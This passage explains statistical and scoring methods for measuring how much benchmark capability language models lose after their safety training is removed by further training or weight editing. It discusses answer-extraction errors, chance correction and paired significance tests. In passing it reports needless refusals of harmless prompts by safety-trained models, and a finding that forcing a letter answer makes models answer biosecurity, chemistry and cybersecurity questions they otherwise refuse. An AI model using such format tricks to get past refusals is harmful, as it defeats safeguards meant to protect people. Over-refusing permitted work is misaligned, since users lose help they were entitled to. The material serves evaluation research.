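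A scoring program can also mark a correct answer wrong when it can read the reply. For *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their choice. They scored the replies once by pattern matching and once with a language model that judged the meaning and agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points. Only 0.5 of those points came from replies the program couldn't read. The rest came from replies where it found an answer but failed to match it to the right option. For instance, a program that checks for "B" may reject "B, iron".

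The error varied greatly even within one model family. Pattern matching lowered Llama-3 8B's score by 23.3 points but Llama-3 70B's by only 1.1. The error might therefore differ as much between an original model and its modified version.

A program can also read the wrong letter. One of the rules in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) takes the first isolated A, B, C or D in the final sentence, so a reply that ends "A nail is the only magnetic object here" could count as option A. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found that 98.5% of the extractions were correct. That is reassuring for their models, but a safety-removal study would need to check each model separately, since the modified model may phrase its answers differently.

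*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), a study of changing a model's behaviour through its stored internal values, extracted answers in three steps. It tried 12 patterns, then looked for the exact text of an option, and finally made the model choose again from the permitted letters. Extraction errors were still common. Forcing a letter recovers many answers, but it also applies a different scoring method to those questions. If the modified model needs this step more often than the original, the two models are no longer scored in quite the same way.

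Refusals by the original model can hide capability loss. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as a chemistry question that mentions poison, and scoring programs normally mark refusals wrong. Suppose the original model can correctly answer 80% of a test's questions but refuses 5% of all questions, whether or not it can answer them, so it scores 76%. If safety removal ends the refusals but reduces the share it can answer to 78%, its score rises by two points despite the loss of capability.

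Young tested for needless refusals with 350 harmless prompts and found significantly fewer of them in 41 of 42 modified models. Many of these prompts superficially resemble harmful requests, so refusals should be much rarer on grammar or school science, but they still need to be counted. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, left out the questions GPT-4o refused on safety grounds. In a paired comparison, a question that either model refuses should be excluded from both scores so that they cover the same questions. Reporting the score with refusals counted as wrong is also useful, because a refusal doesn't help the person who asked.

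Letter scoring largely avoids the problem because the model cannot write a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter, they chose an answer even to questions they refused in open-ended form. This happened in all three subjects, which suggests that the format was responsible. Letter scores therefore measure an original model's knowledge better than they predict what it will tell a user.

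### Checks before trusting the difference

Testing the setup on the original model first can expose a faulty prompt or template before anyone scores the modified model. With comparable settings, the harness should come close to a score that the developer or another researcher has published. *RSI Arena* did this with an NVIDIA model and reproduced six published scores to within 2.7 points.

Evaluators should also report the share of unreadable replies for each model. A rise from 1% to 12% would explain much of a ten-point drop. A low share doesn't prove that extraction worked, as the Qwen-3 32B case shows. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of each model's replies, including some that the program marked wrong.

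Scores below chance are another warning sign. A score of 12% on ARC-Challenge, about half of what guessing would get, almost certainly means there is a problem with the scoring or the format. A low score on CoLA is harder to interpret, because a model that called every sentence unacceptable would get about 31% even with correct scoring. Counting how often the model gave each answer would reveal this.

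The most useful check is to score both models again by a second method. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) scored 22 models both by option letter and by the separate probability of each answer, so the extra work is manageable. If the modified model drops ten points on written replies but only one point on letter scoring, the edit has probably changed how the model expresses its answers. A similar drop under both methods is much better evidence that the model has lost some ability.

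When written replies and letter probabilities disagree, the replies are usually more reliable. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities often misrepresented what instruction-following models then wrote, and warned about this particularly where refusals are likely. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), letter scoring becomes less accurate the more often a model's letter choice differs from its written answer. Researchers should therefore measure how often the two differ, separately for the original and the modified model. If the mismatch rises after safety removal, a drop in the letter score may partly come from the scoring method.

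Replies that no pattern can handle may need a language model to interpret them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a small language model to extract the chosen letter from replies to ARC and WinoGrande questions, with pattern matching only as a fallback. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an even smaller model to judge whether an answer was correct. It agreed with their reference labels on 99.4% of ARC-Challenge replies, compared with 89.0% for pattern matching, and takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. A researcher who has saved both models' replies can rescore them this way without generating them again.

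## Calculating the loss from two sets of scores

Researchers can calculate a loss from two comparable scores in at least three ways, and the choice of method can change which ability appears to have declined most. In the formulas below, *S* is the original model's score, *M* is the modified model's score and *g* is the guessing score.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Point drop | *S* − *M* | How many fewer questions in every hundred does the modified model get right? |
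| Relative loss | (*S* − *M*) / *S* | What share of its correct answers did the model lose, on balance? |
| Chance-corrected loss | (*S* − *M*) / (*S* − *g*) | What share of its advantage over guessing did the model lose? |

The point drop is the easiest to check against a published table. The relative loss accounts for the model's starting score, and researchers call it the "jailbreak tax" for tasks that the model used to refuse. The chance-corrected loss also accounts for the correct answers a model would get by guessing.

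### One model's drops, measured three ways

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two kinds of safety removal, further training and weight editing. It applied each separately to six models with about 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, producing twelve modified models. Three of the originals were ordinary instruction-following models, and the other three were their "reasoning" counterparts, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

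Halloran scored all eighteen models on seven benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). The seventh, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 25 sentences". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it with 541 prompts.

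Averaged over the six models and seven tests, the relative loss was 13.4% after further training and 2.2% after weight editing. Halloran also printed every score, so anyone can recalculate the loss in other ways. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after further training:

| Benchmark | Original | Modified | Point drop | Relative loss | Guessing score | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
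| ARC-Challenge | 53.7 | 43.2 | 10.5 | 19.6% | 25 | 36.6% |
| WinoGrande | 74.0 | 64.9 | 9.1 | 12.3% | 50 | 37.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 82.1 | 71.5 | 10.6 | 12.9% | 25 | 18.6% |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 | 70.9 | 8.7 | 10.9% | 25 | 15.9% |
| PIQA | 80.1 | 73.8 | 6.3 | 7.9% | 50 | 20.9% |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 58.1 | 10.2 | 14.9% | 25 | 23.6% |
| IFEval | 79.9 | 30.9 | 49.0 | 61.3% | 0 | 61.3% |
| Mean | 74.0 | 59.0 | 14.9 | 20.0% | | 30.7% |

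The model's chance-corrected losses on school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (WinoGrande) are almost equal, at about 37% and 38%. The relative losses make the drop in school science look much larger, at 19.6% compared with 12.3%. PIQA has the smallest relative loss of the seven benchmarks, but its chance-corrected loss is larger than that of ARC-Easy or HellaSwag.

The measures disagree because a model can still get some answers right by guessing, however much an edit damages it. If further training had destroyed everything the model used to answer WinoGrande, it would still have scored about 50%, a relative loss of 32%. On ARC-Challenge, the same damage would have produced a relative loss of 53%. Relative losses therefore aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options.

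The accuracy expected from guessing also affects rules about how much loss is acceptable. *TamperBench* caps the loss at a tenth of the original MMLU-Pro score. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a model that starts at 59% can lose about 12% of its margin over guessing. The same cap on WinoGrande would let Llama-3.1-8B lose 7.4 points, or 31% of its margin.

### What the chance correction assumes

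The correction assumes that a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, and all the quantities are fractions of 1, its expected score is

*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives *k* = (*S* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

By this formula, the share of ARC-Challenge questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer without guessing, *k*, fell from 38% to 24% after further training. On WinoGrande, it fell from 48% to 30%. The chance-corrected loss is the relative loss in *k*, because 1 − *g* cancels when one value of *k* is divided by the other.

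Researchers use *k* to put different tests on a common scale. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) applies the formula to tests with different numbers of answer options, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) calls the result "centered accuracy". Some papers might report the simple difference between two centered accuracies, which is a different measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, that difference is 14 points on ARC-Challenge and 18 on WinoGrande. A paper that reports a "normalized" loss should therefore give its formula.

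Real models can also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the three wrong options, and then guesses between the remaining two, will score about 50% on a four-option test without being certain of any answer. Its chance-corrected score would be about one third, as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random. The chance-corrected loss is still the fairest of the three measures for comparing tests, but it isn't a count of forgotten facts.

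The chance-corrected loss also becomes unstable when the original model is barely better than guessing. If a weak model falls from 28% to 26.5% on ARC-Challenge, it loses half of its three-point margin over guessing, even though a few lucky answers could have produced the whole margin. If the original model scores at or below the guessing level, the measure is meaningless and researchers should leave it out.

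The right guessing score is sometimes debatable. RTE has two possible answers, which suggests 50%, but they aren't equally common, and *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives 53% as the score for always choosing the more common one. A fall from 70% to 65% is a chance-corrected loss of 25% if the guessing score is 50%, and 29% if it is 53%.

The difference could be much larger on OpenBookQA, where trained networks scored about 50% without seeing the question. A fall from 70% to 60% is a loss of 22% if the guessing score is the usual 25%, but a loss of 50% if the guessing score is 50%. Using 25% is reasonable for a model that hasn't trained on such questions, as long as the paper states it.

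Scores below chance need a rule too. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the company, which hosts open-weight models, began correcting for chance in its public rankings. It gives an example with two weak models. Model A scores 0 on a written-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. The correction counts B's 40 as 0 because it is below chance, and B then has the higher average, at 5.

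That reversal depends on counting B's below-chance score of 40 as zero. The formula turns 40 into −20, which would give B an average of −5 and leave A ahead with 2. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a study of model training, lets corrected scores go negative. That is the better choice for a study of capability loss, because rounding up to zero would hide below-chance scores, which often reveal a fault in the scoring.

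### The Matthews correlation for CoLA

Accuracy is especially uninformative on CoLA because always answering "acceptable" scores about 69%. Beauchemin and Khoury list shares that correspond to 719 acceptable and 324 unacceptable sentences in the development set.

The Matthews correlation measures how closely a model's answers follow the true labels. It runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (every answer right). Calculating it requires four counts:

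- TP: acceptable sentences that the model calls acceptable
- FN: acceptable sentences that the model calls unacceptable
- TN: unacceptable sentences that the model calls unacceptable
- FP: unacceptable sentences that the model calls acceptable

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here are two invented models with almost the same accuracy:

| | Model with some judgement | Model that always answers "acceptable" |
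|---|---|---|
| TP | 560 | 719 |
| FN | 159 | 0 |
| TN | 160 | 0 |
| FP | 164 | 324 |
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.27 | 0 |

For the second model, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the empty counts with a tiny number. The correlation approaches zero as that number shrinks, so they set it to zero.

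If an edit turned the first model into the second, accuracy would fall by one question in 1,043, and a paper that reported only accuracy would show no loss. The correlation would fall from 0.27 to zero, correctly reflecting that the modified model no longer distinguishes good sentences from bad ones.

Guessing on CoLA already scores a correlation of zero, so the relative loss in correlation is already corrected for chance. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is a 20% loss, and it would be a mistake to also subtract the 69% accuracy that guessing achieves. This fall is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in accuracy, because the two scales differ even near the top. Warstadt and colleagues report that human accuracy of 87% on CoLA corresponds to a correlation of only 0.713.

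Papers often multiply the correlation by 100 and list it beside accuracies, so readers can easily mistake it for one. *GLUE* (Wang et al.) includes both kinds of score in its overall average. Publishing the four counts avoids this confusion, because readers can calculate both measures from them.

### How one test can dominate an average

Llama-3.1-8B's mean relative loss of 20.0% is larger than its loss on any of the six multiple-choice tests. The large drop on IFEval, from 79.9 to 30.9, raises the mean. Without IFEval, the mean relative loss is 13.1%.

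*FinTrace* (2026), a study of AI agents doing financial tasks, checks its averages for this problem by recalculating them with each measure left out in turn and by using the median. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out any one test other than IFEval gives a mean between 20% and 22%. The median is 12.9%, close to the mean without IFEval, so both checks identify IFEval as the outlier.

IFEval also accounts for much of the gap between the two kinds of safety removal. Halloran describes the loss from weight editing as six times smaller than the loss from further training. Without IFEval, the average loss over all six models falls from 13.4% to about 8.7% for further training and rises from 2.2% to about 2.6% for weight editing, which makes the loss from weight editing only about three times smaller.

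For Llama-3.1-8B, the 20.0% mean loss with IFEval is no less valid than the 13.1% without it. A model that ignores instructions is much less useful, and a study that left out IFEval would have missed the largest change. The other six tests are multiple-choice, so an equal-weighted mean gives instruction-following only a seventh of the total. If it counted as much as those six tests together, the mean relative loss would be 37%. Whoever calculates the mean has to judge how much each ability matters, because no formula can determine that.

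### Weighting by test or by question

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the simple mean the default way of combining scores in prominent collections of tests. Researchers can take a simple mean of the tests' scores, so that each test counts equally, or pool all the questions, so that each question counts equally.

Halloran's average counts each test equally. The full test sets of the seven benchmarks contain 31,278 questions, counting each IFEval prompt as one. Gu and colleagues list the sizes of the multiple-choice tests. MMLU and HellaSwag account for 77% of the questions, and IFEval accounts for less than 2%. Llama-3.1-8B's average drop is 14.9 points when each test counts equally and 10.2 points when each question counts equally. Pooling the questions nearly removes the effect of the large drop on IFEval.

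The weights are less uneven in the usual five-test suite, but they still matter. If a modified model loses ten points on RTE and nothing on the other tests, its average falls by 2 points when tests are weighted equally but by only 0.65 when questions are, because RTE has 277 of the suite's 4,259 questions. Weighting tests equally, however, makes each RTE question count more than four times as much as a WinoGrande question, so a few chance answers on RTE can noticeably move the average.

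Equal weighting is usually better for measuring capability loss, because each test covers a different ability and its number of questions mostly reflects how many its makers could collect. Pooling makes more sense for the parts of a single benchmark. The harness lm-eval pools by default when it combines a group of tests, according to *Groups & Benchmarks*, a page of its documentation. The page gives the example of MMLU, where a subject with 200 questions counts more than one with 50. Two researchers could therefore publish different averages from identical scores if only one of them kept the default.

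Averaging the relative losses on each test can also give a different result from calculating the relative loss in the average score. If a model's scores on two tests fall from 80% to 70% and from 20% to 10%, the relative losses are 12.5% and 50%, and their mean is 31%. But the average score falls from 50% to 40%, a relative loss of 20%. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which averages relative changes over 19 pairs of models and benchmarks, warns that a pair with a small starting score can contribute a large change. For Llama-3.1-8B the two calculations give 20.0% and 20.2%, because most of its original scores were similar.

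### How gains cancel losses

An average can also look small because a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had the smallest average loss of the six models after further training, 2.8%:

| Benchmark | Original | Modified | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 48.0 | 49.3 | +1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.6 | +2.0 |
| IFEval | 38.0 | 37.4 | −0.6 |
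| ARC-Easy | 78.8 | 76.8 | −2.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8 | 71.3 | −4.5 |
| MMLU | 68.5 | 63.9 | −4.6 |
| WinoGrande | 66.0 | 60.5 | −5.5 |

The model lost about a third of its margin over guessing on WinoGrande, but the mean relative loss of 2.8% obscures this. Gains on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag offset part of the loss in the mean, and relative loss understates the drops on the two-option tests. The mean chance-corrected loss for the same scores is 8.2%, even with the gains included.

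It's better to report the ordinary average, with the separate changes beside it, than to count every gain as zero. Counting gains as zero would raise the mean relative loss from 2.8% to 3.6%, but it would bias the result. Scores vary a little by chance, so even a harmless edit will raise some and lower others, and an average that ignores the rises would show a loss where there was none.

Leaving out a test can also make the mean loss larger, if the model's score on that test rose. Weight editing raised the IFEval score of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model by 3.0 points and lowered its scores on the six other tests. The model's mean relative loss is 5.5% with IFEval and 7.1% without it. Dropping a test only when that makes the loss look smaller biases the result, so a researcher who recalculates the loss without a test should do so for every model in the study.

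Averaging over models hides differences in the same way. The 2.2% average loss for weight editing combines the three ordinary models, which lost 0.3% on average, and the three reasoning models, which lost 4.0%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning version lost more from weight editing (5.4%) than from further training (2.8%), the reverse of the overall result. Six models are too few to establish that reasoning models are generally more fragile, but 2.2% isn't a good prediction for either group.

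### Which figures to report together

The most important figures are the original and modified models' scores on each test, to at least one decimal place, along with the test's number of questions and guessing score. Readers can calculate every other measure from these. They can't recover the scores from an average relative loss, the only figure some abstracts give.

For each test, the paper should also report the point drop and the chance-corrected loss. The point drop shows when a large chance-corrected loss comes from only a few questions, since a model near chance can lose half its margin over chance by getting a handful more wrong. The chance-corrected loss allows a fair comparison between two-option and four-option tests. The relative loss is optional, but it helps when earlier papers used it. For CoLA, the paper should report the Matthews correlation, preferably with the four counts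 used to calculate it.

An average is a useful summary if the paper explains how it weights the tests and whether it averaged the scores or the losses. The paper should also report the largest single drop, the number of tests on which the modified model improved, and the average without any test that dominates the result. Each drop needs an estimate of its uncertainty, because none of these formulas can be used to distinguish a real loss from chance.

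## Testing whether a drop exceeds noise

A drop of three points on RTE means the modified model got about eight fewer questions right out of 277. The edit may have done real damage, or it may have changed the model's answers to a few questions it was nearly undecided on, with slightly more of them happening to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A researcher who saved both models' answers can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a drop.

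When a program scores answers by their probabilities, the same model gets almost the same score every time, but the drop on those 277 questions could still be due to luck in which questions were chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar ones, and asks how the models would compare on the whole pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model isn't reliably better, because another set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five points.

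### The standard error of one accuracy

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on one sample of questions and the score on the whole pool. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose an original model gets 226 of RTE's 277 questions right, or 81.6%. Its standard error is √(0.816 × 0.184 / 277) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 77% to 86%. The same accuracy on WinoGrande's 1,267 questions would have a standard error of 1.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

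### Why two models need a paired standard error

Suppose the modified model gets 218 questions right, or 78.7%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The drop is 2.9 points. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the drop would be √(2.3² + 2.5²), or about 3.4 points, which is larger than the drop itself.

That formula overstates the standard error when both models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences, which accounts for this.

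For right-or-wrong answers, the calculation needs only a table with two rows and two columns. Here is one for the invented RTE comparison:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 208 | 18 |
| Original model wrong | 10 | 41 |

The modified model lost 18 questions and gained 10, for a total of 28 flips. Each lost question counts as +1, each gained question as −1, and every other question as 0. The drop is the average of these values, (18 − 10) / 277, or 2.9 percentage points.

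The variance follows in a few steps. Let *L* be the probability that a question from the pool is lost and *G* the probability that it is gained. The expected value for a question is *L* − *G*, which is the true drop *d*. The expected square is *L* + *G*, because −1 squared is also 1, and this sum is the flip rate *f*. A variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected value, so

variance for one question = *f* − *d*²

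If there is no true loss, *d* is zero and the variance is just the flip rate. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides it by *n*:

variance of the measured drop = *f* / *n*, so standard error = √(*f* / *n*)

In the example, *f* is 28/277, or 10.1%, and the standard error is √(0.101 / 277) = 0.019, or 1.9 points, little more than half the unpaired figure. The formula includes how often the two models disagree, but not the benchmark's difficulty.

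### McNemar's test

The drop of 2.9 points is 1.5 times its paired standard error. McNemar's test (1947) converts the flips into a probability. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to detect damage to language models, in a version simple enough to explain with coins.

If the edit did no harm overall, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the 28 flips are like 28 tosses of a fair coin. Adding up the chances of 18 through 28 losses gives a p-value of 0.092, which is the probability of a result at least this bad if there were no true loss. By the common 5% convention, the drop isn't statistically significant.

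The 5% threshold shouldn't be treated as decisive. With 19 losses and 9 gains, the p-value would be 0.044, so a single question determines whether a paper can call the drop significant. A confidence interval is more informative. Here it runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 6.6, so the data are consistent with either no damage or a serious loss. A p-value above 5% doesn't show that the edit was harmless, because showing that requires a different kind of test.

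Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which counts only drops in score as evidence of a change. That makes sense when the question is whether the model got worse, but the researcher must choose the test before seeing the scores. Safety removal can also raise a score, for example by ending needless refusals. Researchers who want to report gains as well should use the two-sided test, which doubles the p-value in the example to 0.18.

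Readers who have only a paper's total scores can still use the unpaired standard error as a cautious substitute for the paired one, because the same questions are nearly always hard for both versions of a model. In Halloran's study, for example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B lost 5.5 points on WinoGrande after further training and gained 1.3 on ARC-Challenge. On the full question sets, the unpaired standard errors are about 1.9 and 2.1 points. The WinoGrande loss is 2.9 standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of questions, while the ARC-Challenge gain could easily be noise.

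Wang offers a less cautious shortcut, which is to use the ordinary standard error of one model's score as the paired standard error of a difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are about the same on many tests. For the RTE example, the shortcut gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 when calculated from the flips. Most of Wang's pairs were different models, and a lightly edited copy should agree with its original more often than two different models agree, so the shortcut probably overstates the noise for mild edits.

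### The smallest drop each benchmark can detect

A test's power is its chance of finding a loss that really exists. Researchers conventionally ask for 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest true drop that meets this standard is approximately

smallest detectable drop = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(*f* / *n*)

The first number sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the second sets the power at 80%. The table gives the result in percentage points for three flip rates.

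| Benchmark | Questions | 5% flip rate | 10% flip rate | 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| CoLA (accuracy) | 1,043 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| All questions pooled | 4,259 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The test is weakest on RTE. If an edit truly lowers accuracy there by two points and flips 10% of the answers, the test will detect the loss only about 28% of the time. A finding of "no significant drop on RTE" is therefore very weak evidence that accuracy didn't fall.

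A flip rate of 10% is a reasonable planning figure for moderate edits. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task, and found a median flip rate of 12%. For WinoGrande the median was 9.2%, but a quarter of the comparisons exceeded 22%. These figures come from compression rather than safety removal, and none of these studies offers a comparable survey of modified models, so a researcher should replace the 10% guess with the measured rate after running the benchmark. The flip rate also can't be smaller than the drop, so a model that loses 15 points has flipped at least 15% of the answers.

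The table also assumes that each model answers each question once and that the researcher tests each benchmark separately, without adjusting for the other tests. The last row refers to the drop in the share of all 4,259 questions answered correctly. The formula's normal approximation is slightly rough for RTE, where a 10% flip rate means only about 28 flips.

The formula also treats the questions as independent. This assumption fails on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Miller shows that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times larger. WinoGrande's writers produced sentences in pairs, and CoLA takes many sentences from the same publication, so the drops in the table may be a little optimistic for both. To correct for this, the researcher subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within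 each group of related questions, squares the group totals and sums the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions, is the corrected standard error.

If the models write their replies with some randomness, asking each question several times and averaging the results removes part of the noise, which makes smaller losses detectable without new questions. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing the randomness instead, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the noise between questions.

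Graded scores also help distinguish a drop from noise. Kübler and colleagues scored a compressed model on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, by how closely its answers matched reference answers. The average fell by one point. The p-value was 0.0014 with the graded scores and 0.047 when they first converted every score to right or wrong. Their method for graded scores randomly swaps the original and compressed models' results on each question, repeats this many times, and counts how often the shuffled drop is at least as large as the real one. The same method would work equally well with the probability a model gives the right answer.

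### What counts as noise: the experiments by Kübler and colleagues

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon studied whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. Their largest set of experiments used Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions. They began with four changes that in theory should make no difference: rerunning the same command, using different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor.

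These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding, and that is enough to reverse a near-tie. Gains and losses roughly balanced, and the pooled p-values ranged from 0.56 to 0.92. The test produced no false positives, although one change moved the score on a 756-question benchmark by half a point.

The details are reassuring for the five-test suite. In the identical rerun, nearly all of the flips came from mathematics problems that required written solutions, where 6.6% of answers flipped. The four multiple-choice tests had no flips in 19,741 questions. But changing the processor type flipped between 0.5% and 2.2% of the multiple-choice answers, which would be one to six questions on RTE. Using the same machine and software avoids most of this noise, and scoring the original model twice will show how much remains.

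The next changes tested could actually harm the model. In one, the model stored some of its intermediate values with 8 bits instead of 16. It then missed 1,241 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 1,042 it had previously missed, a net loss of 199 out of 25,282, or 0.79 points. The p-value was 0.000017. An unpaired test would have had a standard error of about 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence of damage. On the larger Llama-3.3 70B, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.29 points, and the pooled test still gave a p-value of 0.025.

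A statistically significant loss isn't necessarily important. A loss of 0.3 points would hardly matter to someone using a modified model, and Kübler and colleagues say that a model with a detectable loss can still be worth using. Their results show that small losses are measurable with about six times as many questions as the usual suite provides.

### Whether flips alone show degradation

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) come close to proposing the number of flips as a measure of damage. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and compared them with the originals on seven tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. Accuracy mostly stayed within two points, which they call negligible, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They argue that a compressed model should behave like its original, and that flips reveal differences that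 accuracy doesn't show.

They also explain why gains and losses come out nearly equal, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. A model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In one compressed version of Llama-2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. About half of the changed wrong answers became right. On tests with two options, such as RTE and WinoGrande, every changed wrong answer becomes right, so even a random disturbance can produce many gains.

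The evidence that flips predict real harm comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks that GPT-4 marked out of ten. Larger models with more flips generally scored lower. Llama-2 70B scored 7.43, while an 8-bit version scored 7.06, and Dutta and colleagues found poorer answers when they read a sample themselves. Some of the smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers put down to noise in the marking. They also concede that flips are only a warning and that a user may never notice the difference.

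Kübler and colleagues object to testing the number of flips, because answers flip even in an undamaged model and there is no natural number to compare against. Losses and gains can be compared with each other, because an undamaged model should have equal numbers of each. Two of their compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama had similar flip rates but different results. One flipped 8.7% of the answers and gained 11 more questions than it lost, while the other flipped 9.0% and was the model with the 0.79-point loss. A rule that treated a 5% flip rate as a sign of damage would have flagged both. It would also have missed the damage in a version of the 70-billion-parameter model that flipped only 4.2% of the answers but lost 0.61 points, with a p-value of 0.000013.

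Kübler and colleagues also question the idea that a change of up to two points is negligible, and the figures in Dutta and colleagues' own paper support them. The 8-bit Llama-2 70B, whose writing had become worse, lost 0.55 points on MMLU, with 3.3% of the answers flipped. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the paired standard error is about 0.15 points and the loss is about 3.6 standard errors. The drop therefore exceeds noise, and accuracy seemed unchanged only because nobody had calculated the noise.

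For safety removal, Kübler and colleagues have the better argument. Compression is meant to preserve behaviour, so any flip is a small failure. But someone who removes a model's safety training wants its behaviour to change, and a flip from a wrong guess to a lucky right one isn't lost capability. The flip rate is still worth reporting, because it determines the standard error and shows how many answers the edit changed. It is more informative alongside a baseline, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model or changing its software. If 1% of answers flip when the original model is run twice and 12% flip after the edit, the edit changed many answers, whatever happened to the total score.

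### Testing several benchmarks at once

Running more benchmarks raises the chance of finding a drop by accident. If an edit does no harm and each of five tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Halloran's twelve modified models and seven benchmarks make 84 comparisons, and about four of them would look significant even if no model had gotten worse.

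The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five benchmarks, each drop then needs a p-value below 0.01. This controls false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect. On RTE, the smallest detectable drop at a 10% flip rate rises from 4.7 points to 6.0. Holm's method controls false alarms equally well and misses slightly fewer real losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

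Often the first thing to establish is whether the model got worse at all. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the benchmarks into one answer:

- The **pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and runs McNemar's test on the totals.
- The **largest-drop test** divides each benchmark's net loss by the square root of its number of flips and takes the highest result. It then simulates fair coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce a maximum that high.
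- **Fisher's method** takes the logarithm of each benchmark's p-value, adds them up and multiplies by −2. It compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are benchmarks.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ by extending the earlier RTE comparison to the whole suite, with about 10% of the answers flipped on each test.

| Benchmark | Lost | Gained | Point drop | One-sided p-value |
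|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59 | 45 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| RTE | 18 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| WinoGrande | 72 | 55 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| OpenBookQA | 29 | 21 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66 | 51 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| All questions | 244 | 182 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

Together, the drops are strong evidence of a loss, although none is significant on its own. The pooled p-value is 0.002 and Fisher's method gives 0.012, but the largest-drop test gives about 0.30 because no benchmark stands out. A paper that tested the drops one at a time might therefore report no detectable damage from the edit.

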